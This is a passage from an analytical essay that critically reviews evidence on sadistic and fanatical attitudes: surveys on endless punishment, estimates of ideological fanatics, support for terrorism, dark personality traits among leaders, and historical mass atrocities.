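| Met the inclusion criteria | 130 | 100% |
| Agreed that we should create hell | 66 | 51% |
| Also chose "Forever" | 33 | 25% |
| Also said that at least 1% deserve it | 14 | 10.5% |

Half of the people who agreed with punishing the evil "forever" chose a shorter punishment when asked how long it should last. Some may have thought the threat of eternal hell was a useful deterrent even if nobody stays there forever. Others were probably rushing. The researchers suspect that many respondents, who were paid per survey, read the question as simply asking whether they approved or disapproved of evil people. In the American and British samples the drop was much smaller, from 18–20% who agreed with the statement to 11–14% who met the full rule.

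Random clicking alone cannot explain the final figures. A person who clicked at random would agree with the statement three times in seven, choose "Forever" once in eleven, and almost always put the slider at 1% or more, so they would meet all three conditions about 4% of the time. People who always picked the last option are a bigger problem, although the attention checks and the 110% rule should catch many of them. Answers were similar, though somewhat less punitive, in a stricter sample of 748 people, which excluded anyone who was not fluent in the survey's language or whose written comments showed no serious engagement.

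Filtering out careless answers doesn't make the remaining respondents typical of their country. Pakistanis who answer online surveys are already unusual, and the 13% who met every criterion are more so. If Pakistan supplied a sixth of the original sample, only about 67 Pakistanis remained and seven of them met the rule, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 20% given sampling error alone.

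Comparisons between countries are even weaker. The researchers recruited their main American and British samples through one website, Prolific, and the samples in the other four countries through another, Positly. The two websites attract different people. Among Americans, 39% of Prolific respondents were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of Positly respondents, which is much closer to the figure in representative surveys. Professional translators worked on the questions, but "deserving" or "evil" may still cover different people in different languages. A gap between 12% and 22% could therefore reflect the website, the translation or how carefully people answered as much as it reflects national values. Still, a minority in every sample gave the extreme answer repeatedly, even in the countries with the better data.

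### Whether an answer could become an act

The usual objection to such results is that people say things in surveys that they would never do. The researchers accept this, and hope that the answers don't reflect real commitments. But they reply that powerful AI could make acting on a wish as easy as stating it, since the system would carry out whatever a person asked for. They see this as the next stage of a long trend in which killing has come to require less direct involvement. The crew of the Enola Gay, for example, probably could not have killed the people of Hiroshima by hand, but they were able to drop a bomb on them.

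The reply is right that squeamishness and effort have protected many victims, and that an obedient machine would remove both protections. It is less convincing about thoughtless answers. Half of the Pakistanis who supported hell gave a shorter punishment when asked again, so a system that carried out its user's wishes would have to decide which answer to act on. Asking once more might be enough to spare the victims. The main concern is people who would give the same answer every time, even after someone had explained what it meant, and no survey has yet counted them. The general public's answers also matter only to the extent that ordinary people, or rulers who share their views, control such a system.

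### The estimate of 500 million to 1 billion fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or roughly 6–12% of the world's population, are ideological fanatics today, but describes this figure as highly uncertain. Its main proxy is support for ideological violence, on the reasoning that people who endorse violence against a group are usually certain of their beliefs and hate the group. The data come mostly from the American polling organisations Pew Research Center, Gallup and PRRI, which specialises in religion.

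| Group | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | About 20% of US adults agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over American society (PRRI, 2023). Roughly 15% of African Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified (Pew, 2008–09). |
| Radical Muslims | About 400 million | Around 350 million support the death penalty for leaving Islam, and 150 million think suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified (Pew, 2013). |
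| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little data |
| Radical communists and others on the far left | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers, plus smaller movements elsewhere |

The groups total between 655 million and 1.1 billion people, a range the essay lowers to allow for overlap between them.

Several of these questions are poor measures of fanaticism. The one about Christian dominion does not mention violence, and someone could agree with it and do nothing more than vote for religious candidates. The American and African figures add up to about 150 million people, so no specific survey question supports the other 50 to 100 million Christians in the estimate. For ethno-nationalists, the essay considers a PRRI finding that 40 million Americans think patriots may have to resort to violence to save their country.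 It sets the finding aside as too ambiguous because many respondents may have imagined fighting a foreign invader.

The question about the death penalty for leaving Islam is a better measure, because wanting to execute people for changing their beliefs plausibly shows certainty, hatred and acceptance of violence together. But some respondents may have been repeating what they take to be religious law without wanting anyone to enforce it. The number could also be too low, since Pew did not survey Saudi Arabia or Iran.

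In Gallup's polls from 2001 to 2007, about 7% of Muslims considered the attacks of 11 September 2001 completely justified, which would be 140 million of today's 2 billion. About 37% considered them at least partly justified, which would be 740 million. The choice of cut-off therefore changes the estimate by 600 million people, which is more than the width of the essay's final range.

Another weakness is that the last of those polls took place nearly 20 years ago, before the rise and fall of ISIS. The essay applies the percentage from the 2008–09 African survey to today's much larger Christian population, which assumes that opinion has not changed. And because each group answered different questions, the table cannot show which religion or ideology has the most fanatics.

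The surveys show that very large numbers of people give alarming answers, but they are weak evidence of how many combine dogmatic certainty, hatred and acceptance of any means. If only one in five of the people counted has all three, the total is 100 to 200 million. That would still be enough to supply a movement or a dictator, so the case for concern hardly depends on the exact number, and access to power matters more. The essay classifies only three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), and together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

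### Support for terrorism in 53 countries

Newer data come from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers questioned representative samples of adults, mostly face to face, between 2017 and 2021. Respondents rated how justifiable terrorism is as a political, ideological or religious means, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In *Radicalization in Context*, Joshi, Hruschka and Sabic-El-Rayess analysed the answers of 59,758 people in 53 countries. Most people chose 1, and the researchers wanted to separate complete rejection from any openness to terrorism, so they counted any answer above 1 as support.

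By that rule, their country counts imply support of about 4% in Germany, 6% in Egypt, 9% in Britain, 18% in the United States, 58% in South Korea and 74% in the Philippines. It is hard to believe that most South Koreans are open to terrorism in any ordinary sense. The rule probably counts many people who avoid the ends of any scale, or who answer 2 only because they can imagine an exception, such as sabotage against an occupying army.

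The ranking also differs from the one for eternal punishment. About 22% of Pakistani and 13% of Chinese respondents gave an answer above 1 on terrorism, but in the six-country survey a larger share of Chinese than Pakistani respondents wanted to create hell. This suggests that either wanting endless punishment and accepting terrorism are different attitudes, or at least one of the surveys measures its attitude badly.

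Joshi and colleagues found that people who went without food, medicine or safety were more likely to justify terrorism, as were people who approved of rule by the army or by religious authorities. A one-standard-deviation rise in approval of religious rule would move someone from a 20% chance of justifying terrorism to about 23%. People who valued living in a democracy were less likely to justify it.

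People who said that God was important in their lives were also less likely to support terrorism. The same calculation gives a fall from 20% to about 16% for them. Regarding one's own religion as the only acceptable one had no reliable effect on average, though it was more closely linked to support for terrorism in countries with more religious freedom. These results count against treating devotion as a sign of fanaticism. Two of the six-country survey's fanaticism measures are statements about how much respondents do for their religion, and a charity worker could agree with both.

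The study's acknowledged limits are that it relies on one question, includes no low-income countries and does not measure behaviour. Survey answers can differ greatly from behaviour. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) notes that surveys have put American support for political violence at anywhere from 8% to 40%. Even 8% would be about 20 million adults, yet political violence makes up little more than 1% of violent hate crimes in the United States.

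### How to find out who would act

A better survey would combine the World Values Survey's random sampling with much more specific questions. Respondents would read about a particular act, including who suffers, for what offence, for how long, and whether anyone could stop it later. The same people would answer reworded versions of the questions a few weeks later.

Repeating the questions matters because mistaken answers can outnumber sincere ones when a view is rare. Suppose that 1% of people truly want endless punishment and that 3% of the rest give the same answer by mistake. About 4% would then appear to want it, three-quarters of them by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, only about 0.1% of people would make them twice, so counting only those who gave the answer both times would lower the figure to about 1.1%, nearly all of them sincere. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of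 error on a share that small would be about 0.2 percentage points.

To learn what people would do, researchers would also have to vary how much it costs to punish someone. Participants could sentence a wrongdoer in a simulation and decide each day whether the punishment should continue. Some would have to pay a small amount each day to continue it, while for others it would continue for free unless they stopped it. If many more people let it continue when it was free, that would support the worry about obedient AI. But most participants would know that the wrongdoer was imaginary, and persuading them that he was real would be hard to justify ethically.

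Tracking real violence avoids that difficulty, but such violence is rare. If one adult in 100,000 commits a violent political crime each year, following 60,000 people for ten years would yield about six offenders. Comparing convicted extremists with similar people who never offended would need far fewer participants. But it would identify people willing to risk prison or death for their beliefs, and someone in command of an obedient AI might face neither risk.

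## Studies of dark traits in people who gain power

People with high levels of dark traits seem to reach positions of power somewhat more often than others, but most of the measured differences are small. Such people might want power more, compete for it with fewer scruples, or impress those who choose leaders. Power might also make people more callous. The explanation matters because screening before an appointment cannot identify people whose character changes only after they take office.

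### Psychopathy among managers

The best-known evidence comes from Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), who assessed 203 corporate professionals with the PCL-R, the interview-based checklist for psychopathy. Eight of them (3.9%) reached the usual cut-off, about three times the PCL-R figure of 1.2% for the general population.

With only eight cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Companies had also picked the people in the sample for management training, so the sample represents neither ordinary managers nor chief executives. According to *What is malevolence?*, the high scorers communicated well and thought strategically, but managed people badly and were rated poorly by their subordinates.

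Sanz-García and colleagues found a pooled figure of 4.5% for adults in general, and 12.9% in samples of managers, executives and some other professionals. The ratio is again about three, but studies used different tests and cut-offs, which could account for some of the gap.

### Wanting power more

People with dark traits fairly consistently report more interest in power. Houston (2019), cited in *What is malevolence?*, found that all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger motivation to gain power. The link with sadism may be due to its overlap with the other traits. VU Amsterdam's *Extraverted and lacking integrity* (2026) describes research in which students and working adults who wanted to climb the career ladder were often either very extraverted or less concerned with integrity.

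Self-doubt may widen the difference. In *To Lead, or to Follow?*, Guillén, Jacquart and Hogg start from the theory that people who feel unsure of themselves look for a group and a leader to follow, which makes them less keen to lead. They argue that a strong drive for dominance counteracts this effect in people with dark triad traits. If so, such people may be more likely than others to step forward in a crisis.

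In *Leader emergence and affective empathy*, a study of 96 people, becoming a leader correlated at 0.25 with a desire for personal power but at −0.25 with psychopathy. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that all dark traits help people gain power.

Many leadership experiments place participants in groups whether or not they would have sought to lead, so they miss the effect of who seeks leadership roles. If callous people were twice as likely as others to apply for promotion, and employers treated all applicants alike, callous people would still be twice as likely to be promoted.

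### Competing with fewer scruples

People willing to lie or threaten have options that more honest rivals lack, but these methods also make enemies. Anderson, Sharps, Soto and John (2020) measured people's personalities before they began their careers and asked about their power at work roughly 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had not gained more power than others. Their aggressiveness helped them gain power, but their lack of generosity cancelled the benefit.

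This is strong evidence about ordinary workplaces, because the researchers measured character before anyone had power, but it is weaker evidence about places where a contender can imprison his rivals. *What is malevolence?* cites Colgan (2013), who argues that revolutionary politics favours ambitious, ruthless and risk-tolerant leaders.

Dark traits do not seem to improve job performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 people and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were associated with poorer performance. A newer meta-analysis, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, also found that people with psychopathic traits performed worse, and that they behaved more often in ways that harm their employer. If companies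 promoted people strictly on performance, these traits would make promotion less likely.

### Making a good impression

Psychologists distinguish leader emergence (whether others come to see someone as a leader) from leader effectiveness (how well that person leads). In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) combined 18 samples on emergence, with 3,131 people in total. Most of these samples were of students, many of them in group discussions without an appointed leader. For effectiveness, the researchers used only samples of working adults. The table shows the correlation between narcissism and each outcome, corrected for measurement error.

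| Outcome | Correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|
| Emergence, all samples | 0.16 |
| Emergence, raters had known the person for less than a week | 0.18 |
| Emergence, raters had known the person for a week or more | 0.09 |
| Effectiveness, all observers | 0.03 |
| Effectiveness, rated by supervisors | 0.04 |
| Effectiveness, rated by subordinates | 0.12 |
| Effectiveness, rated by the leaders themselves | 0.29 |

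Narcissists tend to dress well, joke and look sure of themselves, which impresses strangers. This advantage seems to shrink as people get to know them, although the two estimates of leadership emergence are too imprecise to settle this. In an earlier study that Grijalva and colleagues cite, group members first described narcissists as confident and entertaining, but some weeks later described them as hostile and arrogant.

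Extraversion explained the whole link between narcissism and becoming a leader. Among equally extraverted people, narcissists were no more likely than others to become leaders. Groups therefore seem to choose outgoing people and get some narcissists along with them. This finding is useful for designing a selection process, but it does not lower the number of narcissists who end up in charge.

Psychopathic tendencies are also weakly linked to becoming a leader. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) analysed 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found a weak positive correlation, which appeared in men but hardly at all in women. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

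### Leading well

Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak negative correlation with leadership effectiveness and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which the leader inspires followers and attends to their needs.

For narcissism, the average relationship is near zero, but it follows a slight curve. In six samples totalling 1,713 people, Grijalva and colleagues found that moderately narcissistic leaders got the best ratings from their supervisors, while those with very low or very high narcissism scores did worse. An organisation that judged its leaders by results might therefore remove some of the most extreme narcissists, but the curve is so shallow that many would keep their positions.

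*Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combined 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership, meaning harmful conduct towards subordinates or the organisation. This is far larger than any link between narcissism and becoming a leader. Dark traits may therefore have only a small influence on who gains power but a considerable influence on how leaders treat the people under them.

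### What candidates report about themselves

*Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022) surveyed candidates in six German state elections and got 1,632 usable responses. Candidates rated six statements about spite, manipulation and similar traits from 1 to 5. Their average was 2.50, about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than the average for German students in another study.

That gap is hard to interpret because the students had answered different questions. One of the six statements for politicians was that the respondent wants rivals to fail, and another was that some things are best hidden to protect one's reputation. A kind candidate might agree with both during an election campaign. But age may have made the gap look too small. Scores fell by about 0.005 points for each year of age, so if the candidates were on average 20 years older than the students, their age would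 have lowered their scores by about 0.1 points.

The candidates who won scored 0.13 points lower on dark traits than those who lost, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for broader personality traits. This is evidence against elections rewarding dark traits, at least in German states. But it covers only the last step, after parties have chosen their candidates. If callous people are more likely to stand for office, even voters who ignore character will elect a disproportionate number of them.

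### Ratings at a distance

National leaders rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so researchers ask experts to rate them. Nai and Toros (2020) compared such ratings for autocrats and for other leaders who had competed in elections, and the autocrats scored higher on dark traits. The sample included few autocrats and none who never face an election. The experts also knew which leaders had jailed their opponents. If they rated a leader high on psychopathy because he had jailed opponents, that rating cannot also explain why he jailed them.

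Maier and colleagues cite a related study by Nai (2022), in which 49 leading candidates from 22 countries averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. This equals 3.6 on the scale used for the German candidates, 1.1 points above their average. Top politicians may have darker traits than state candidates, but the gap may also arise because politicians rate themselves too favorably or experts rate them too harshly.

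Historians' ratings of US presidents have similar problems. The historians were supposed to describe each man as he was before he took office, but they all knew how his presidency had turned out. *What is malevolence?* cites Watts and colleagues (2013), who found that presidents scored higher on grandiose narcissism than the general population. The more narcissistic presidents tended to get higher ratings for greatness, but also faced more impeachment attempts. Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) found that bold presidents performed better by several measures. They treated boldness as part of psychopathy. Other psychologists dispute this, since a brave and kind person can be bold too.

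Partisan bias can also distort expert ratings. Suppose 80% of the experts lean left and the rest lean right, and every expert rates politicians from the other side 0.5 points too dark. The average rating will then be 0.4 points too high for right-wing politicians and 0.1 points too high for left-wing ones, which creates a gap of 0.3 points even if the two groups are equally dark. Adding more experts with the same mix of leanings would not remove the gap. Researchers could instead give equal weight to left-wing and right-wing experts, or ask people to rate speeches and letters without knowing who wrote them.

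Self-reports offer a partial check on bias in expert ratings, because an expert's politics cannot affect how candidates rate themselves. In the German survey, a far-right candidate's predicted score was about half a point higher than a far-left candidate's, so the similar pattern in expert ratings is probably not due to bias alone. However, right-wing candidates may be more willing to admit to toughness. Ideological extremism was also separately, though less strongly, linked with dark traits on both the left and the right.

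### What voters like

In *Populist Voters Like Dark Politicians*, Nai (2022) found that people with populist attitudes, who see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite, were more favourable than other voters to candidates with dark traits. They may admire the ruthlessness itself, or tolerate it because they think only a ruthless leader can defeat the elite. A politician can win a party's nomination without appealing to most voters, and loyal supporters of the party may then vote for him even if they dislike him.

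A leader can also change what his supporters will accept. Neuroscience News' *Dark Personality Traits in Politicians Fuel Political Polarization* describes a University of Amsterdam study in which supporters of politicians with dark traits were more hostile to the other side. The pattern was stronger among voters who identified more closely with the leader. Voters who are hostile to the other side have less reason to punish a leader for mistreating it.

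*What is malevolence?* cites evidence from Nai and Maier (2023) that narcissism and extraversion help politicians most in turbulent times. Studies of stable democracies may therefore understate how much dark traits help people win power during a war or revolution.

### Whether power corrupts

If power itself makes people callous, leaders could score high on dark traits even if nobody had selected for those traits. To test this, experimenters have to decide who gets power. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) did this using games with real money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. Leaders divided payments between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how many options the leader could choose from.

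In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers and when they had more options. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher on honesty made fewer corrupt choices at first, but power still made them more corrupt. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

The testosterone finding is less secure. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a large study of young adults, found no link between testosterone in their hair and how much money they shared with another player. It did not vary participants' power, so it does not directly contradict Bendahan and colleagues.

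Other research suggests that the effect of power depends on a person's character. *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did. It also cites an experiment in which students who cared about getting their fair share used power selfishly, while students more willing to help others did not. Power may therefore bring out traits people already had as well as change them.

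Taking extra money in a game is very different from torturing prisoners, and nobody has shown that power makes people want others to suffer. But if power makes people even modestly more selfish, that would be a reason to limit what leaders can do, however carefully they were chosen.

### How small advantages add up

Suppose 2% of people have highly elevated dark traits, and each of them is *a* times as likely as anyone else to reach the top. Then:

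Share at the top = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + 98)

A threefold advantage gives 6 ÷ 104, or about 6%. A tenfold advantage gives 20 ÷ 118, or about 17%. If someone must pass five stages to reach the top, an advantage of only 1.5-fold at each stage compounds to about 7.6-fold (1.5⁵), which gives about 13%.

Comparing these figures with the research requires converting correlations into shares. The table does this for narcissism, using the two correlations with leadership emergence from Grijalva and colleagues. Each entry is the share of leaders who would come from the most narcissistic 2% of the population if narcissism and leadership appeal both followed bell curves and the people with the most appeal became leaders.

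| Correlation | One person in 10 leads | One in 10,000 leads | One in a million leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.16 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.16 amounts to slightly less than a twofold advantage in becoming a team leader, and more than a fivefold advantage in reaching a position that only one person in a million reaches. Small effects can therefore add up, but only if the trait keeps helping at every stage.

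Dark traits may not help people equally at every stage of their rise. People who decide on senior appointments have often known the candidates for years, and may no longer be swayed by their charm. If dark traits multiplied a person's chances by 1.5 at each of the first two of five stages but cut them by a fifth at each of the other three, the overall advantage would be only 1.15, and 2.3% of people at the top would have these traits. In a dictatorship, the advantage could instead grow at later stages, because scruples may become more of a handicap the higher someone rises.

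Even a modest increase in the share of leaders who are malevolent matters when many people hold great power. If 2% of leaders were malevolent, a group of ten chosen independently would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. If 13% were malevolent, the chance would be about 75%. The danger depends on how much harm one leader can do without the agreement of the other nine.

All these estimates concern narcissism, psychopathy or dark traits in general. Maier and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied everyday sadism in politicians. Narcissists' charm may help them win office, but there is no comparable evidence that sadism helps. Sadists may still benefit from the other dark traits they tend to have.

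## Historical evidence on leaders, ideologies and atrocities

The historical record shows what cruel or fanatical people did when they had power over millions, which surveys and experiments cannot show. But the cases are few and differ in many ways, and everyone who assesses the leaders already knows how many people died, which may bias their judgments.

### Stalin, Mao and Hitler

The evidence of personal cruelty is best for Stalin, because the Soviet state kept records. During the Great Purge, he and his closest colleagues approved 383 lists naming about 44,000 people, most of whom the secret police then shot. In January 1939 he sent regional officials a telegram confirming that the Party leadership had permitted torture since 1937. Althaus and Baumann add that he gave detailed instructions for torturing particular victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. The claim about loved ones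 comes from the political scientist Betty Glad's 2002 work on malignant narcissism in tyrants, so it is less directly documented than the lists. The lists and the telegram prove that Stalin ordered torture and murder, but they don't prove that he was sadistic, because a callous man who merely found torture useful could also have signed them.

The claim that Mao enjoyed cruelty is less secure. Althaus and Baumann write that he took pleasure in watching torture and imitated what his victims went through. Their source is *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that specialists have disputed ever since it appeared. Andrew Nathan, a scholar of Chinese politics, objected that readers could not check many of its sources, which include anonymous interviews. In 2009 Gregor Benton and Lin Chun published a collection of academic responses, many of them highly critical,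 called *Was Mao Really a Monster?*

The evidence that Mao was responsible for mass violence extends beyond that book. The historian Frank Dikötter, whom Althaus and Baumann also cite, used Communist Party archives for his account of it. In 1927, 22 years before he ruled China, Mao wrote that it was necessary to create terror for a while in every rural area. This is good evidence that he accepted terror as a method, but it doesn't show that he enjoyed it.

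The story that Hitler loved the film of the 1944 plotters' executions comes from Albert Speer, a convicted war criminal who spent his later years distancing himself from Hitler. For all three men, the case for sadism is therefore weaker than the case for callousness.

Althaus and Baumann also treat the dictators' personality cults as a sign of colossal narcissism. But Dikötter argues in *How to Be a Dictator* (2019) that such cults helped rulers stay in power. When everyone has to praise the leader, nobody can tell who means it, so plotters struggle to find one another. Even a dictator who wasn't narcissistic would therefore have had a reason to build a cult.

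The best way to avoid inferring a leader's character from the death toll is to use evidence from before the atrocities. This evidence tends to be clearer about ideology than about character. Mao and Hitler published their views on violence, whereas the most famous early warning about Stalin is a note Lenin dictated in January 1923, in which he called Stalin too rude and suggested that the Party remove him as general secretary. Rudeness is weak evidence that a leader will commit atrocities, since many rude politicians never kill anyone.

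Stalin died of a stroke in March 1953. Within five weeks, his successors ordered the release of more than a million prisoners and dropped the charges against a group of doctors, many of them Jewish, whom Stalin had accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, banned torture during interrogations. The ideology, the Party and most of the officials had not changed, so Stalin himself must have made a large difference to the level of repression.

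It is harder to say whether Stalin's character was the reason. Beria had organised purges and had prisoners tortured, yet he signed the order against torture. Stalin's successors also shared an interest in ending a terror that could have killed any of them. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the ruler mattered, apart from the system, than that his personality mattered, apart from his position.

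### 116 atrocities since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* uses a list of 116 events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people each, rather than a hand-picked set of dictators. These events killed about 266 million people in total, 181 million (68%) of them in the ten worst. The essay lists fanaticism as a major cause of eight of those ten. It attributes the other two mainly to greed (King Leopold II's rule in the Congo) and rivalry between great powers (the First World War).

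Althaus and his co-authors classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths by type of regime and by whether the motive was fanatical. Authoritarian regimes concentrate power in one leader or party but tolerate some private independence, while totalitarian regimes try to control almost all of life.

| Classification | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
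| Neither label | 39 million | 15% |
| *All motives* | *253 million* | *100%* |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies and non-state groups | 24 million | 10% |
| *All regimes* | *253 million* | *100%* |

The essay gives most of these figures, and the rows for "neither label" and for democracies and non-state groups come from subtraction. The totals are consistent, but the percentages are shares of the 253 million deaths in the larger events. As shares of all 266 million deaths, they would be 65% for fanatical actors and 58% for totalitarian regimes.

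Fanatical totalitarian regimes caused 138 million deaths, 90% of all deaths under totalitarian regimes. Outside those regimes, fanatics caused 36 million of the remaining 100 million deaths. Since fanaticism and totalitarianism nearly always occur together in the worst cases, the totals cannot show which matters more. The essay argues that fanaticism comes first, because Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views for years before they built their regimes. Lenin, for example, declared in 1913 that Marxist doctrine was all-powerful because it was true.

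The death tolls are uncertain, but this has a limited effect on the shares. The essay gives "over twenty million" deaths for the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought China's Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million. Using the higher figure would raise the fanatical share to 74% and lower the totalitarian share to 50%. But Qing armies killed many of the victims. If the original calculation attributed all 20 million deaths to fanatics and only half should be, the fanatical share falls to 65%.

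### Famines, slavery and the charge of circularity

Decisions about which deaths to include make a bigger difference. The essay counts only intentional killing where the records allow, but its totals for the Taiping Rebellion, the Congo and the Dungan Revolt in north-western China include deaths from hunger and disease. It includes the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It excludes the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, because those deaths seem to have been an unintended result of delusional farming policies. It excludes the famines in British India for a similar reason. It also excludes the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800.

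The table adds these deaths one group at a time, using round figures of 30 million for the Indian famines and 30 million for the two slave trades combined. It counts both groups as non-fanatical, which is debatable.

| Deaths counted | Fanatical share if the Great Leap Forward was fanatical | Fanatical share if it was not | Totalitarian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 69% | 69% | 60% |
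| Plus the Great Leap Forward | 72% | 61% | 65% |
| Plus famines in British India | 65% | 56% | 58% |
| Plus the two slave trades | 59% | 51% | 53% |

Even in the case least favourable to the essay's argument, fanatics caused about half of the deaths. That case is biased against the argument because it adds slavery from before 1800 but not religious wars and massacres from the same centuries. Still, including the slavery deaths makes indifference and greed look much more important. Counting animals would change the results completely. The essay leaves out factory farming, which it calls arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

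One reader of the essay objected that it is circular to select intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. An author replied that people also kill intentionally for land, resources or personal glory, and that two of the ten worst cases were not mainly motivated by fanaticism. The author added that including famines would raise the question of why pandemics, cancer and ageing should not count too. The essay counts only intentional deaths on the grounds that intentions are the better guide to future harm.

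This answers the charge of strict circularity, but people who know that a regime murdered millions will still find it easier to call the regime fanatical. Althaus and his co-authors say that they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. In a better test, independent coders would classify regimes using only speeches and party programmes from before the killing, with the names removed.

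The meaning of these figures also depends on how many people fanatics ruled. If fanatics governed an average of 10% of humanity since 1800, they would have caused about 20 times as many deaths per person ruled as everyone else did: (69 ÷ 10) ÷ (31 ÷ 90). If they governed half of humanity, the ratio would be only 2.2. The result also depends heavily on the Second World War, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion, even though the sample contains 116 events. These four cases are not independent, because Hitler and Stalin fought each other and Mao took Stalin's state as a model.

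### When a leader dies by chance

A leader's effect on a country is hard to measure because, as *National Leadership and Economic Growth* explains, conditions in the country also affect who governs it. For instance, coups are less likely when the economy is growing, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. The ideal experiment would assign rulers to countries at random, so economists have looked for events that come close to doing this.

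Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. They found that economic growth changed more after these deaths than at other times, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. Because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, this suggests that leaders themselves affect growth. China's economy, for example, grew much faster in the decades after Mao's death in 1976 than it had under his rule.

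Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, put the standard deviation of leaders' contributions in that research at about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over 20 years, a leader one standard deviation above average would leave the economy about a third larger. However, few of their estimates for individual leaders were statistically significant, so leaders can matter a great deal on average even when growth figures don't show which ones were good.

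Economic growth is a poor proxy for cruelty. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the same two economists who had studied natural deaths, examined democracy and war instead, comparing what followed successful and failed assassination attempts. Luck often determines whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, and 13 minutes later a bomb there killed eight people. The study covered about 300 attempts from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect. Successful assassinations also seemed to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened major wars.

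Both studies tested whether replacing a leader has an effect, but neither measured the leaders' personalities. A country might democratise after a dictator's death because he was unusually ruthless, or because any sudden vacancy gives reformers a chance to act.

Studies of leaders' traits have the opposite weakness, since they measure the person but cannot randomise who rules. Althaus and Baumann cite a finding that more altruistic American presidents used force less often. They also cite Byman and Pollack (2001), who compared leaders in similar positions. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Hafez al-Assad in Syria both ran Baathist dictatorships, but Saddam invaded two neighbours within ten years while Assad was generally cautious abroad. Assad was still brutal at home, where his forces killed thousands of people in 1982 while crushing an uprising in the city of Hama.

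Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) used a far larger sample, covering the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. Former rebels, and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat, were the most likely to start military disputes and wars. This shows that a leader's past helps to predict aggression, but not whether rebellion makes people more violent or attracts people who are already violent. These studies also do not cover torture or the killing of civilians, which are more relevant to s-risks than wars between states.

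### Mass killing as a strategy

Some political scientists give hatred and sadism little role in their explanations of atrocities. In *Final Solutions* (2004), Benjamin Valentino argues that mass killing is usually a calculated policy. Leaders adopt it when they think it is the best way to reach their most important goals or defeat a serious threat, often after milder methods have failed. They need only a fairly small number of killers and a passive public, so widespread hatred is unnecessary.

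Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so a government that cannot find the fighters may attack the villagers instead. Valentino and two colleagues tested this on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They found that mass killing was much more likely in guerrilla wars than in others, and even more likely when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the government.

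Resources can create a similar incentive. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021) builds on the work of Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner (2015), who modelled this incentive and tested the model with data from the second half of the twentieth century. Suppose a country divides its oil income between two ethnic groups according to their size, and the larger group makes up 60% of the population. If the larger group kills half of the smaller one, its share of the income rises from 60% to 75%. If the country depended on wages and taxes instead, the killing would also destroy much of the income. Ordinary greed can therefore be a stronger motive for mass murder in a country that depends on oil.

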